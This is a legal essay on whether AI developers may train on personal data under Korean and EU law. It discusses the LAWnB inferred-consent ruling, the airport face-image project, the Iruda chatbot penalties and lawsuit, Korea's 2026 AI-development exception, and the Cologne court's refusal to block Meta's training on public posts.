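On the constitutional right, the judges found for LAWnB after weighing the professor's interests against those of the company and its customers. For the professor, they considered whether he was a public figure, how public the data were by nature, whom he had originally published them for, and what kind of harm the use could cause. They weighed these against the right of the company and its readers to know, the readers' freedom of expression, the company's freedom to do business, and economic efficiency for society. The judges classed the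 professor as a public figure because law professors influence public policy and train the country's lawyers. The profile contained nothing sensitive, and students choosing a university or firms commissioning research had a legitimate interest in it. The judges also noted that LAWnB had not acted against any wish he had expressed.

The second question was harder because PIPA generally requires consent for collecting personal information and giving it to others, whether or not it is already public. The Supreme Court held that people who make their data public, themselves or through someone else, thereby consent within a certain range to others collecting it and passing it on. Requiring separate consent within that range would go against the person's own wish to publish and make both sides spend money on a meaningless procedure. The court added that people keep control of their data after publication.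 Under Article 20 of PIPA, a company that holds published data must, on request, tell the person where it got the data, why it uses the data, and that they have the right to have the use stopped.

A court determines the range of this inferred consent objectively, from the nature of the data, the form and audience of the publication, and the purpose that these suggest. It then asks whether the new use changed the audience and whether it has a considerable connection with the original purpose. LAWnB had shown the same facts to a similar public, for the same reason that the university had put them online, so its use was within the range of consent. The judges limited this finding to the period up to about the day the company received the professor's claim, and did not discuss the six weeks that the entry stayed up afterward.

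### How far inferred consent stretches

A developer that scraped the same university website would easily meet some of these conditions. The profile is neither sensitive nor restricted to particular readers, and the interests the judges weighed in LAWnB's favor, such as business freedom and economic efficiency, apply at least as well to a company building a widely used model.

A developer would not lose merely because a professor who let his department publish his career could not have foreseen language models. The professor could hardly have foreseen a commercial legal website either when a printed directory listed his year of birth in 1992, yet the Supreme Court still found consent. Its test concerns what the publication objectively indicates, so the link between the old purpose and the new one matters more than what he actually foresaw.

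Much then depends on how a court describes the purpose of publishing the profile. If the purpose was "making my career known to anyone who is interested", it might cover a chatbot that accurately answers a question about the professor, since LAWnB provided roughly the same service. Training is further from that purpose. The developer uses the profile, along with billions of other pages, to adjust a general ability to produce language, which has no particular connection with informing students about their teachers. Inferred consent may therefore fit a correct answer better than the training that made the answer possible. It fits an incorrect answer least well, because the Supreme Court relied on LAWnB having reproduced what the professor had published.

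Control after the event is harder to provide in AI training. LAWnB could end the use by deleting one entry. A developer that receives an objection can remove the profile from its dataset and leave it out of the next model, but the current model's weights already reflect it. The Supreme Court treated this later control as the protection that remains when nobody asks for consent beforehand, so the argument for inferring consent is weaker where an objection comes too late to have much effect.

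An objection made before the scraping should count for more. Because the judges relied on the absence of any contrary wish, a professor who added "no AI training" to his page would have a good argument that he had never agreed. It is less clear whether a general instruction to crawlers in the university's robots.txt file would have the same effect, because the university controls that file. The judgment therefore supports an opt-out for people who know about the scraping and can object where the scraper will see it.

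Jonas has a simpler argument. The inference applies to people who published their own data, directly or through someone acting for them, but his neighbour posted about his illness without asking for his consent. Health data are also very different from the professional details that made the professor's case easy. A developer would need another legal basis for using Mina's post, most likely legitimate interests.

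Korean scholars disagree about whether the Supreme Court should have invoked consent. Critics object that it approved a use of data without the permission PIPA requires. Son defends the result, arguing that PIPA's consent rule allows presumed consent when a public figure's published data are used without harm to their personality. But he insists that people must be able to stop the use quickly and effectively. *개인정보자기결정권과 이익형량* (2024), or "Informational self-determination and the balancing of interests", finds no ground in PIPA for the broad use of published data. It bases the ruling on general principles of civil law and on the balancing of interests that Korean courts already used before PIPA.

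The disagreement matters to developers. If the ruling rests on consent, an express refusal should normally bar use of the data, and the ruling does not cover data about people who never published anything. If it rests on balancing, a refusal is only one consideration, which a court could weigh against the benefits of a model. The second reading suits developers better, but it also lets a court consider harms unrelated to consent, such as harm from a false statement.

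A later case suggests that balancing now matters more than inferred consent. In *2020다239045 손해배상(기)* (2024), the Supreme Court of Korea ruled on 17 June 2024 on a professor's damages claim against a website that published ratings of academics. The website had added evaluations that the professor had never published, so the argument that he had consented by publishing did not fit well. The judges restated the balancing test from the LAWnB case, left out the passage on inferred consent, and upheld the Seoul High Court's ruling for the website. They gave considerable weight to free expression on matters of public concern, but said that a critic may not insult someone in a degrading way or distort facts about them beyond some exaggeration. A chatbot's invented claim that a professor had plagiarised a book would cross that limit if a court treated the output like a person's statement, a question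 neither judgment addresses.

The Constitutional Court long could not correct the Supreme Court on such points, because nobody could bring a constitutional complaint against a court ruling. Financial News' *First Constitutional Complaint Against Court Rulings Concerns 'Syrian Deportation Order Case'* (2026) reported that this changed on 12 March 2026. Someone who loses an AI training case in the Supreme Court may now be able to ask the Constitutional Court whether inferred consent respects the right to informational self-determination.

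### Face images from the airport

The Constitutional Court has already had a case against the state over AI training. From 2019 the Ministry of Justice and the Ministry of Science and ICT ran a project to develop AI that identifies and tracks people. They gave face images and other data from immigration checks to 24 private companies, which used the data to train and test algorithms. Neither Korean nor foreign travellers had consented.

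The collection almost certainly contained about 170 million items. Law.co.il's *South Korea*, a report on an Israeli legal news site, gives that figure for face images and cites documents that the Korean government disclosed. Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Dismisses Petition Over Providing Immigration Biometric Data to Private AI* gives 170 million in its subheading but 1.7 billion in its text. The larger figure looks like a translation error, because Korean counts large numbers in units of 100 million, called *eok*, and 1.7 *eok* is 170 million.

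The travellers filed two constitutional petitions between December 2021 and July 2022. They argued that face data are highly sensitive and closely tied to the person, and that the project violated human dignity, privacy and informational self-determination. On 26 February 2026 the Court unanimously dismissed both petitions because they did not meet the conditions for a ruling, so it did not decide whether the project was lawful.

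A petitioner must normally still have something to gain from a decision. The Court found that the use of face data for training had ended in December 2021 and that the images had been destroyed in March 2022, so there was nothing left to stop by the end of the filing period. The Court can make an exception when the state may act in the same way again, but it saw no concrete risk of that. The ministries had abandoned the project after press reports and protests from civil society groups, and the Minister of Justice had told the Court that there were no plans to resume it or start a similar one.

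More than four years passed between the first petition and the dismissal. An AI project can easily start and finish in that time, so a government that promptly deletes its data and promises not to repeat the project may never have to defend it. The travellers were in a weaker position than the telephone subscribers of 2022. The Court rejected the subscribers' complaints about individual requests for data, but it could still examine the statute that allowed the requests because the statute remained in force. German judges could likewise rule on Hamburg's police analysis law, even though the police there had never used it. The airport petition challenged the use of the images, which had already ended.

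The dismissal leaves open whether the state may work with private companies to develop a product from data that people must hand over at a border. LAWnB would not help the ministries, since travellers who show their faces to an immigration officer are not making them public, but the fingerprint decisions might. The ministries could say that a face image, like a fingerprint, merely identifies its owner, and that the project served the same border control for which officials had taken the pictures. The travellers could answer that the 2015 majority set fingerprints apart from other biometric data, and that a camera can record a face at a distance without the person's knowledge. They could add that the ministries could have trained the system on images of volunteers, though the ministries would probably reply that volunteers are too few or too unlike real travellers.

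It is also unclear what happened to the algorithms. The court's reasons, as reported by Asia Business Daily, cover the end of the project and the destruction of the face data, but not any models that the 24 companies had trained on the data. If such models still exist, deleting the images did not undo their training. A court that treated a trained model as a continuing use of the travellers' data could less easily have found that their interest had lapsed.

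## The Iruda chatbot and Korea's new exception for AI development

The PIPC took up its first case about AI training in January 2021, before any Korean court had ruled on the subject. Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up, ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love. Users gave the apps their conversations from KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging service, and the apps analysed what the messages revealed about the relationship. Scatter Lab then used the same conversations to build Iruda, a chatbot that played a 20-year-old student and talked to people on Facebook Messenger.

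The think tank Future of Privacy Forum (2021) describes the case as the first use of PIPA against an AI system. Iruda attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month. Some of them complained that it made racist, homophobic and ableist remarks, the press took up the story, and the PIPC opened an investigation on 12 January.

### Private messages as training data and as replies

Scatter Lab trained its algorithms on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 app users, without removing or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. It also put about 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a database, from which Iruda picked its replies. Iruda could therefore send a stranger the exact words a real woman had written to her boyfriend.

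A language model of the kind that might train on Mina's post generates new sentences and only sometimes reproduces one it has memorised, whereas Iruda's reply database reproduced old sentences by design. This was worse for the women but easier to undo, because an engineer can find a sentence in a database and delete it. Nobody could remove the 9.4 billion messages that way once Scatter Lab had trained a model on them.

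The figure of 600,000 also leaves out many of the people concerned, because often only one person in a conversation will have installed the app. Like Jonas, the others had no dealings with Scatter Lab, and a friend or partner had passed on what they wrote. Even perfect consent from the app's users would not have counted as consent from these other people.

### Eight violations

The PIPC announced its decision on 28 April 2021. It found eight violations of PIPA, according to *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, Jo's report in a Korean business newspaper. Five concerned the two apps. Scatter Lab had not properly informed users and obtained their clear consent. It had collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent, and had processed information about users' sex lives without separate consent. It had kept the data of people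 who closed their accounts, and had neither deleted nor set apart the data of people inactive for over a year. Two more violations concerned Iruda itself: the children's data again, and the use of the chats beyond the purpose of collection. The eighth concerned files on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that the apps did not check ages, and that the company was accused of collecting data on more than 200,000 children.

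Scatter Lab had listed "new service development" in the apps' terms, which users accepted by logging in. The PIPC held that logging in on those terms was not explicit consent, because the phrase did not let users foresee that their messages would train and run a chatbot. Jo reports that the PIPC also found a restriction of users' control over their information and a risk of harm they could not predict. If such a phrase were enough, it would cover any later product, and purpose limitation would restrict very little. Scatter Lab also could not rely on the consent the Supreme Court inferred from publication in the LAWnB case, since nobody had published these chats.

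From October 2019 to January 2021, Scatter Lab also had a smaller set of messages on GitHub, together with AI models. These 1,431 KakaoTalk messages contained 22 first names, 34 locations, and details of gender and relationships. Article 28-2(2) of PIPA requires anyone who gives pseudonymised information to others to leave out anything that could identify a person. Jo says the locations included the district and neighbourhood, while the Future of Privacy Forum reports that they excluded both. If Jo is right, a first name, a neighbourhood and details of a romantic relationship could well be enough for an acquaintance to recognise someone.

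The penalty was 103.3 million won (about 92,900 dollars at the time), consisting of a fine of 55.5 million and a further penalty of 47.8 million. That is roughly 172 won, or 15 US cents, per app user. The PIPC's chairperson, Yoon Jong-in, acknowledged that even the experts had disagreed about the case. A company might now pay far more because, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, PIPA allows penalties of up to 3% of global annual revenue for inadequate security measures.

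### The promise to destroy the model

Scatter Lab had offered a more drastic remedy three months earlier. Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* reports that on 15 January 2021 the company promised to destroy Iruda's whole database and the conversation model it had trained, once the official investigations ended. Jo and the Future of Privacy Forum mention corrective measures only in general terms. Neither mentions a PIPC order to destroy the database or the model, like the model deletion orders that the American Federal Trade Commission has issued.

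Destroying the model removes everyone's data from it at once, including that of the chat partners, whom nobody had counted. But Scatter Lab's promise did not cover the original conversations in the two apps, which the company kept and deleted only for users who asked. This amounted to an opt-out, which chat partners who had never used the apps were unlikely to hear about.

The company also insisted that there had been no danger. It told Koo that the database consisted of separate sentences without identifying details, and that the model had learned only patterns of conversation, stored as vectors (lists of numbers). But the PIPC found that names, phone numbers and addresses had gone into training. Storing the patterns as numbers doesn't guarantee safety, since researchers have extracted personal details from ChatGPT, whose weights are also only numbers. Testing a model's output is necessary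 to know whether it can repeat an address.

### The users' lawsuit

Some of the users sued, and on 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in their favour. *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that the court found no clear and meaningful consent. The court also rejected Scatter Lab's defences that it had sufficiently pseudonymised the data and that the training was scientific research.

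Both defences rest on Article 28-2(1) of PIPA, which allows the use of pseudonymised information without consent for statistics, scientific research and archiving in the public interest. Both therefore had to succeed. Messages that still contain phone numbers are hardly pseudonymised, because a phone number can identify its owner. The research argument had some basis, because PIPA's definition of scientific research includes technological development and privately funded work. But if a court accepted it for a commercial companion chatbot, the research exception would cover almost all AI development.

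Kim Hyun-kyung, in *「개인정보 보호법」상 "가명처리"와 "개인정보 처리정지권" 해석의 합리화 방안 검토*, a study of pseudonymisation and the right to have processing stopped, notes that courts have excluded that right for data that are already pseudonymised. If Scatter Lab's defence had succeeded, its users would have lost the right to opt out as well as the right to consent.

Scatter Lab could fairly complain that it lacked official advice. The PIPC's pseudonymisation guidelines of April 2022 covered only structured data, such as tables, and according to the Seoul law firm Hwawoo (법무법인 화우, 2024) the commission did not extend them to images, speech and video until February 2024. Free text is hard to pseudonymise because an anecdote alone can identify a person. But the company had left in phone numbers, which a simple search can find.

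The court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won per person (Lee 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*). Paying all 600,000 users the minimum would cost 60 billion won, almost 600 times the PIPC's penalty, but the order benefits only those who sued. Scatter Lab appealed, and Hogan Lovells lists the case as still under appeal. The appeal court does not appear to have ruled.

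A later ruling may help Scatter Lab. Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Leaked in Hacking... Mere Anxiety Not Subject to Compensation* reports that on 4 December 2025 the Supreme Court refused damages to a man whose data had leaked in a hacking attack, because he could show only anxiety and no concrete harm. Many Iruda plaintiffs may be unable to show that anyone recognised them. They can answer that Scatter Lab itself chose to use their private messages for its own product. This seems a strong distinction, since the man in the hacking case lost control of his data through an outsider's crime.

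### Guidance for public pages and for users' data

In July 2024 the PIPC published the guide that accepts legitimate interests as a basis for training on public data. In August 2025 it published broader guidelines on generative AI, covering systems from planning to operation. They are not binding, but Baker McKenzie expects them to influence how the PIPC investigates. A developer that relies on legitimate interests must adopt safeguards, such as checking where the data came from, filtering the output and documenting its criteria in the privacy policy. When it announced the guidelines, the PIPC also warned that indiscriminate scraping can infringe people's rights even if the data are public, according to Asia Business Daily's *Guidelines for the Processing of Personal Information for Generative AI Development*.

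The guidelines treat data from a company's own users separately. Shin & Kim list three options for training that goes beyond the original purpose. The company can show that the new use is connected to the original purpose, under PIPA's rule on additional use, pseudonymise or anonymise the data, or find a separate legal basis, such as new consent.

None of these grounds would have made it lawful to use the messages for Iruda. Scatter Lab had collected them to give relationship advice, which has little to do with a student character that chats with strangers, and the people who wrote them could not have foreseen that use. The company had not pseudonymised the data, and the consent it had obtained was invalid. The rule for public data did not apply because the messages were private.

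The guidelines give websites more power to opt out than they give the people described on them. Developers should leave out content that its publisher has marked against scraping. Mina's forum could therefore keep her post out of a Korean developer's training data, but Jonas could only ask the forum to do so. Baker McKenzie reports that developers should also give individuals feasible ways to exercise their rights and clearly explain any technical limits.

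The word "feasible" matters most for people who want their data removed from a trained model. Machine unlearning would change the model so that it behaves as if it had never used their data, but no developer can yet do that reliably on request, so the guidelines give people no claim to it. A developer can probably comply by deleting the person's data from its collection, leaving it out of the next training run and using an output filter to block certain answers in the meantime. Shin & Kim add that companies need an accessible way for people to report harmful output and have it remedied.

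Because personal data is so difficult to remove after training, the advice on preparing the data helps most people more than the advice on their rights. The PIPC wants developers to delete or disguise resident registration numbers, bank account numbers and card numbers before training. These numbers have a recognisable format, so software can find them in billions of pages, but it can't find a sentence about a neighbour's epilepsy the same way.

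### The exception passed in 2026

In early 2025 Min Byung-deok of the Democratic Party and Ko Dong-jin of the People Power Party each introduced a bill to let companies train on their users' original data for a new purpose without getting new consent. A parliamentary committee merged the two bills, and the National Assembly passed the result on 20 August 2026. According to Jang Yu-mi (장유미, 2026) in *AI 개인정보 특례 내년 3월 시행* ("AI exception for personal information takes effect next March"), the amended law will apply from 9 March 2027.

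The new Articles 28-12 to 28-15 let a company or public body use personal data that it has already lawfully collected to develop AI, beyond the original purpose and without asking again. Development includes improving an existing system. BKL's *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, sets out three conditions. First, the development must be difficult to do with anonymised or pseudonymised data, given the kind of data and its relevance to the technology. Second, the applicant's safeguards, such as a secured environment for processing, must meet a standard set by decree. Third, the purpose must include the public interest, the protection of the people concerned or of others, or social benefit, and the risk of unjustifiably harming anyone's interests must be "manifestly low".

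The Act requires all three conditions, as both BKL and Shin & Kim make clear. The PIPC's English press release puts an "or" between the difficulty of using pseudonymised data and the public interest, which wrongly suggests that either is enough.

Applicants also need a decision from the PIPC in each case, which is why Shin & Kim call this a "de facto permission regime". Bang Eun-ju (방은주, 2026), in *개보위법 개정안 국회 통과* ("PIPA amendment passes the National Assembly"), reports that an expert committee will examine applications, and that the PIPC will decide within 30 days, or within 15 if it has already handled a similar case. Where the data are sensitive or the effect on people is serious, the applicant must first assess the risks and submit the results. The PIPC can attach conditions. It must publish the applicant's name, the main points of the review and a summary of any risk assessment, and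 the applicant must describe the use in its privacy policy.

With each approval, the PIPC also decides which protections in PIPA to suspend. These can include purpose limitation, the duties to tell people where their data came from and how it is used, the special rules for sensitive information and resident registration numbers, and limits on sending data abroad for processing. BKL notes that a parliamentary committee added wording to make clear that approval does not lift all of these automatically. The PIPC cannot suspend people's rights to see, correct and delete their data, or to have its use stopped. However, PIPA lets a company refuse to stop a use for which a statute makes special provision, and developers may argue that the exception is such a provision.

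After approval, the PIPC must check regularly that the company keeps to the terms. It must halt all processing under the exception if the company obtained approval by deception, no longer meets the conditions, has failed without good reason to start within six months, or can clearly no longer achieve its purpose. It is uncertain whether a halt would also stop the use of a model that the company has already trained. The power covers the processing of personal information, so the answer depends largely on whether the model's weights contain any.

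The PIPC published a draft decree detailing the exception on 23 November 2026 and will take comments until 4 January 2027 (Lee Kyung-tae, 이경태, 2026, *개인정보위, AI 개발 특례 시행령 입법예고*, "PIPC gives notice of decree on the AI exception"). Under the draft, a company must name a person responsible for the data and destroy the data once it no longer needs them (Park Jin-young, 박진영, 2026, *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정*, "A responsible person for personal data in AI development"). Developers of high-risk systems must also assess the risks beforehand and strictly control access (Park, 2026, *AI 개발에 개인정보 활용 길 열려*, "Way opens for personal data in AI development"). Destroying the training data protects people against leaks and further reuse. If the final decree does not also cover models, it will leave open the question the airport project raised about models that remain after their training data are gone.

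### Would Iruda qualify?

The real Iruda would be rejected before the PIPC considered the three conditions, because the exception covers only data that the applicant collected lawfully. Scatter Lab lacked valid consent, had taken data from children without their guardians' permission, and had kept messages that it should have deleted. The exception can replace missing consent to reuse data, but it does not excuse unlawful collection.

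Suppose a more careful company had run the same two apps. It obtained proper consent to analyse relationships, turned away children under 14 and deleted data on time, and it now wants to train a chatbot on the messages. Even before any training, it is doubtful that the company lawfully holds the chat partners' messages, since the partners agreed to nothing. It would need another legal basis for holding those messages, probably legitimate interests, and would have to pass PIPA's strict balancing test.

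The company would then have to explain why pseudonymised messages would not work. Jang lists natural language as a typical candidate for the exception, because pseudonymising it can destroy the manner of speaking the AI is meant to learn. That is a good reason to keep slang and jokes, but not phone numbers. Scatter Lab maintained that Iruda needed only patterns of conversation. The PIPC should require the company to remove names and contact details in any case, and consider the exception only for what remains.

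Safeguards look like the easiest condition to meet, since the company could process the messages on closed servers, log every access and publish no samples on GitHub. BKL describes the exception as covering new models, improvement and performance testing. On that reading, it would not cover the reply database, because sending users' own sentences to strangers is not development. The company would need separate consent for the 100 million messages behind Iruda's replies, however secure its training environment was.

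The purpose would be harder to defend. Both BKL and Jang advise applicants to cite benefits such as better security, user protection or accessibility rather than rely on convenience or efficiency. The company could claim that a companion chatbot relieves loneliness, and "social benefit" is vague enough to include that. It would still have to show that using messages people wrote to their partners, some of them about sex, poses a manifestly low risk. Because the data are sensitive, it would very likely have to submit a risk assessment, which ought to show that the model could repeat a message to someone who recognises its author. The PIPC should refuse on this ground, or approve only a version from which the company has removed intimate content.

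In practice, a refusal is less certain than the written rules suggest. In 2021 the PIPC spent about a hundred days on the Iruda case, consulted industry, lawyers and civil society, and found the experts divided. Under the new procedure it would have 30 days to decide. If it approved a first companion chatbot, it could approve the next similar one in 15 days.

Approval would change little for the users and even less for their chat partners. Users could read in the privacy policy that the company was training on their messages and could ask it to stop, but former users would have little reason to look there. To find the policy, chat partners would have to guess which app their friends had once used.

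The exception does not help a developer who scraped Mina's forum, because BKL reads it as excluding the collection of new data. The forum's operator, however, already holds the post, perhaps lawfully, and could apply to train a model on it. But the sentence about Jonas's epilepsy would count as sensitive information and trigger a risk assessment.

### The arguments for and against

The government's argument starts with the kinds of data AI now uses. Bang gives the example of self-driving vehicles, which must learn from people's posture, small movements, and position relative to cars and other objects. Blurring or replacing these details can remove what the system is meant to learn. Developers say the same of voices and conversation. The PIPC's chairperson, Song Kyung-hee, also links progress in AI directly to national competitiveness.

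Before the amendment, the government made exceptions through its regulatory sandbox, a scheme that suspends certain rules for an approved trial. *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야* ("AI must move toward innovation while testing safety"; Kwon Eun-gu, 권은구, 2026) describes three approvals from 2026. One lets a trauma unit record video of emergency patients, many of them unconscious, if it asks for consent afterwards and disguises their identity. Another lets delivery robots learn from original street footage, and the third covers an app that detects phone fraud by comparing voices. Sandbox permission lasts two years, or four at most. The PIPC argues that such exemptions, which come from laws meant to promote industry, did not guarantee enough protection, and that a permanent rule belongs in the data protection statute under a specialist supervisor. This is a fair point about the sandbox, but compared with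 the ordinary rule of separate consent, the exception still takes a decision away from the person.

Kwon, a patent attorney, does not oppose the sandbox but points out that the patients, pedestrians and callers never applied to take part. Neither did the friends and partners in the conversations used to train Iruda, and the exception makes this situation permanent.

In April 2025 the lawyers' association Minbyun and three other civil society groups submitted an opinion opposing the two original bills, under the heading *인공지능 개발 목적이면 개인정보보호 의무는 패스?* ("Do data protection duties get a pass if the purpose is AI development?"). They argued that "AI technology development" could cover almost anything, and that the bills' safeguards were no more than the ordinary duties of anyone who handles data. They feared that training on original data would allow individuals to be profiled, and pointed to Iruda,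 which they said had revealed real names, account numbers and addresses. Their most fundamental objection was that the PIPC would decide on the use of personal data in place of the person concerned, with no duty to notify anyone and no opportunity for the person to demand correction, deletion or an end to the use.

They also doubted that the PIPC would be strict, because in their view it had begun to define personal information narrowly, tolerated the mass collection of data on people's online behaviour, and acted like a ministry for industry. Kyoungsic Min, in *Trusting the regulator, not the rules*, raises the same problem more soberly, arguing that the amendment moves trust from companies that answer for their own decisions to a regulator that decides for them, and that someone must then supervise the regulator. In January 2026, thirteen organisations including 참여연대 announced an opinion,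 *국가AI행동계획안에 대한 시민사회 의견서 공개*, that accused the government's wider AI plan of opening original personal data to a few AI companies.

The final Act addresses some of this. It requires the PIPC to choose which protections it suspends, and the rights to correction, deletion and stopping a use are not on the list. But the terms "AI technology development" and "social benefit" are still vague and exclude little. The main limit is therefore the requirement of manifestly low risk, and its strength depends on how the PIPC applies it. The Iruda decision is some evidence that the commission can be firm with a company, but it came after almost a year of unlawful use and amid public anger. The PIPC decides on approvals before any harm occurs, when there is usually no scandal and the applicant supplies most of the information.

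### The constitutional standard

The groups based their argument on the Constitutional Court's definition of informational self-determination in the 2005 fingerprint case. That decision supports their view that people should decide how their data is used, but it also upheld compulsory fingerprinting, so it does not establish that consent is always necessary. The exception must pass the proportionality test and, under Article 37 of the constitution, leave the essence of the right intact.

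The exception has a clearer basis in statute than the police's use of fingerprints had, because a specific law permits the reuse and parliament debated it for that purpose. The German judges of 1983 would probably still object that the law, which covers hospitals, shops and dating apps, does not define its purpose precisely for any subject area, but the Korean court has asked for less precision. Case-by-case review by the PIPC may also make up for some of the breadth, as long as its published decisions show what it was willing to accept.

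Proportionality depends on whether milder alternatives exist, as it did with fingerprints. The Act already includes one, because it applies only where anonymised or pseudonymised data make development difficult. But "difficult" is a lower bar than "impossible", and an applicant can always argue that more detailed data would produce a better model. Parliament could also have required companies to notify users and let them refuse before training begins. This would respect users' decisions and still leave most of the data available, since few people use such opt-outs. The Constitutional Court would find an advance opt-out hard to dismiss if it described the state's aim as workable AI in the public interest. If it described the aim as the best possible AI, any opt-out would fail as an alternative because it would serve that aim less effectively.

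The exception looks weakest on notice. The law on telephone subscribers' data was held unconstitutional in 2022 because it did not require notice. Under the AI exception, the PIPC may suspend individual notices, leaving only notice in the privacy policy and on the PIPC's website. A developer can argue that this is more than the subscribers had, because anyone can read a public notice. That argument works for an app's current users, but it is unconvincing for a chat partner who doesn't know the app exists. The right to stop a use is of little value to someone who never hears of that use.

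A court could apply the 2022 reasoning to the PIPC's approvals. Due process binds the state, and although companies would be the main beneficiaries, the PIPC is a state body and would be lifting the duty to notify. A challenge would also be less likely to lapse than the airport petition, because the statute will remain in force when any single project ends. Given the conditions and the supervision, the Court would probably uphold the exception as a whole, but it might require some form of individual notice where the company has people's contact details. Scatter Lab could have notified its 600,000 users through the apps, but it had no comparable way to reach the people they had been talking to.

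## Meta's use of public posts before the Cologne court

Korea's new exception requires a company to get the regulator's approval before it reuses customers' data for AI, but Meta needed no such approval to train its AI on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. On 14 April 2025, Meta announced that it would start on 27 May, relying on legitimate interests, and that users could object through a form. The plan covered whatever adult users had made public, including profile pictures, comments, Marketplace reviews, activity in public groups, and photos, videos and audio with their metadata. According to Meta's notice to users, which PPC Land (2025) reproduces in a translated court judgment, the data would go back to the day each person opened their account. Meta also planned to use people's conversations with its AI.

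Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April 2025 and applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction on 12 May. German law lets such associations sue over data protection breaches on behalf of consumers in general. The court refused the injunction on 23 May (case 15 UKl 2/25), and Meta began training four days later. The judgment, which the association has put online, concerns only the public posts because the association did not pursue claims about exchanges with Meta's AI.

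### A year of negotiation with regulators

Meta had first planned to start the training in June 2024. It told its lead supervisor, the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), in March, and users learned of the plan from a change to the privacy policy. On 6 June noyb, a privacy organisation founded by the Austrian lawyer Maximilian Schrems, said it had complained to authorities in eleven countries. The law professor Paulina Jo Pesch summarises noyb's objections in *AI hot mess* (2025), which is highly critical of Meta and the court. The organisation argued that the new policy allowed Meta to use non-public data as well as public posts and gave people no effective right to be forgotten. Meta replied that it would train only on public content. It postponed the start after the DPC and the consumer association also raised concerns.

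The DPC then asked the EDPB for an opinion, which the board adopted in December 2024. Meta revised its plan, and the DPC consulted the other European authorities and recommended further changes. The resulting plan included the objection form and measures to remove identifying details from the posts. The DPC did not prohibit the training, but told Meta to report in October 2025 on whether its measures were working.

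Not every regulator agreed. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, cites press reports that the data protection commissioner of Hamburg, where Meta has its German office, had opened urgent proceedings to bar Meta from training on data about people in Germany for at least three months. The DPC published its position in a one-page press release the night before the Cologne hearing on 22 May. Pesch points out that the release did not refer to any article of the GDPR.

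### Purpose and necessity

The judges examined the case only summarily, as is usual in urgent proceedings. Meta had to justify its plan, but only had to show that its factual claims were more likely true than not. The judges then applied the three conditions that the EU's highest court has set for relying on legitimate interests: a legitimate purpose, necessity, and a balancing against the rights of the people concerned.

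Commercial aims can be legitimate interests if they are clear, real and current. Meta said it wanted to offer an assistant, adapted to regional customs, that answers questions in chats, helps plan holidays, drafts texts and generates images. The judges found this aim precise enough, and not speculative, because training was about to begin. They noted that a company relying on legitimate interests must also meet its other duties under the GDPR, such as accuracy and purpose limitation. But the association had not focused on these duties, and the judges thought Meta could often still comply with them once the AI was running. The judgment therefore contains little on purpose limitation, the rule that Scatter Lab had broken with its users' chats in Korea.

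On necessity, the association argued that Meta could use anonymised data, synthetic data (artificial data that imitates real data), or only people's exchanges with its AI. It also wanted Meta to show that it needed every item. According to Taylor Wessing, Meta credibly showed that it had considered alternatives such as synthetic data and that they would not work equally well. The judges refused to set requirements that no developer could meet, since that would make legitimate interests useless as a basis for training. They added that scraping the web would intrude more on people's rights because Meta's safeguards would not apply there.

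This step depends on how the judges described the aim, as it did in the Korean fingerprint cases. If Meta's aim is an AI adapted to regional customs as well as possible, any smaller collection of local posts will serve that aim less well. Nobody had measured how much the posts would improve the model, and Pesch doubts that even Meta knew. The judges nevertheless thought it more likely than not that Meta needed the posts.

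### Weighing the interests

The balancing depended on how seriously training affects people and whether they could have expected it. The judges considered only the effects of training itself, because they thought harm from what the AI might later produce, such as disinformation, was not yet foreseeable and people could take separate action against it. Anyone could already read the public posts and find them through search engines, so the judges did not usually expect training to have new social or professional consequences. They did think training interfered with people's right to decide how their data is used. They acknowledged that a model may memorise personal data and repeat it to an unlimited number of users, that people cannot see how it works, and that data can be deleted after training only to a limited extent.

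The judges thought Meta's safeguards reduced these risks. Taylor Wessing reports that the company removed direct identifiers such as names and telephone numbers. Meta also added the text to the dataset in fragments, without links to user profiles. Both sides agreed that this did not make the data anonymous. Users had about six weeks to keep their posts out of the dataset, either by making them non-public or by objecting.

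Meta had a weaker case on what users could reasonably expect. The judges held that users had to expect AI training only for posts from 26 June 2024 onwards, the date Meta had originally announced. Before that, few people knew what training an AI involved, and Meta's terms forbade others to scrape its platforms. The judges also refused to base users' reasonable expectations on the industry's habit of scraping. The Hamburg commissioner, whom they heard as an expert authority, preferred 27 May 2025 as the starting date. He distinguished AI that merely improves a service people already use from a model that anyone can use independently of that service, which Meta was building.

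The judges allowed Meta to use more than a decade of older posts unless the writers objected in time, despite finding that the writers could not have expected anyone to use the posts for AI. They reasoned that people who cared could use the objection form, and that the interests of those who did not could not outweigh Meta's. They gave Meta's interest great weight because the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, aims to make Europe a leader in trustworthy AI.

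The judges acknowledged that the form did nothing for people who appear in someone else's posts, who can prevent the use only if the account holder acts. Meta's interest still prevailed, mainly because the judges considered the remaining intrusion fairly slight. They drew on a paper by the data protection authority of Baden-Württemberg, which explains that a detail appearing only once in a huge dataset will probably not reappear unchanged in the output. This reasoning is sound for the average post but less reassuring for someone whose story many users copied and shared. Researchers had also extracted training text from Meta's own Llama models by the time Pesch wrote.

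### Sensitive data in other people's posts

The ban on special category data in Article 9 of the GDPR was a bigger obstacle. The judges accepted that the dataset would certainly contain such data. Under the case law of the EU's highest court, a post counts as health data if readers can infer someone's state of health from it. If a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole dataset under the ban.

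One exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves. The judges applied it to what users post about themselves in public accounts, because these users know that anyone can read their posts. The exception does not cover what people post about others, since only the person concerned can give up this protection.

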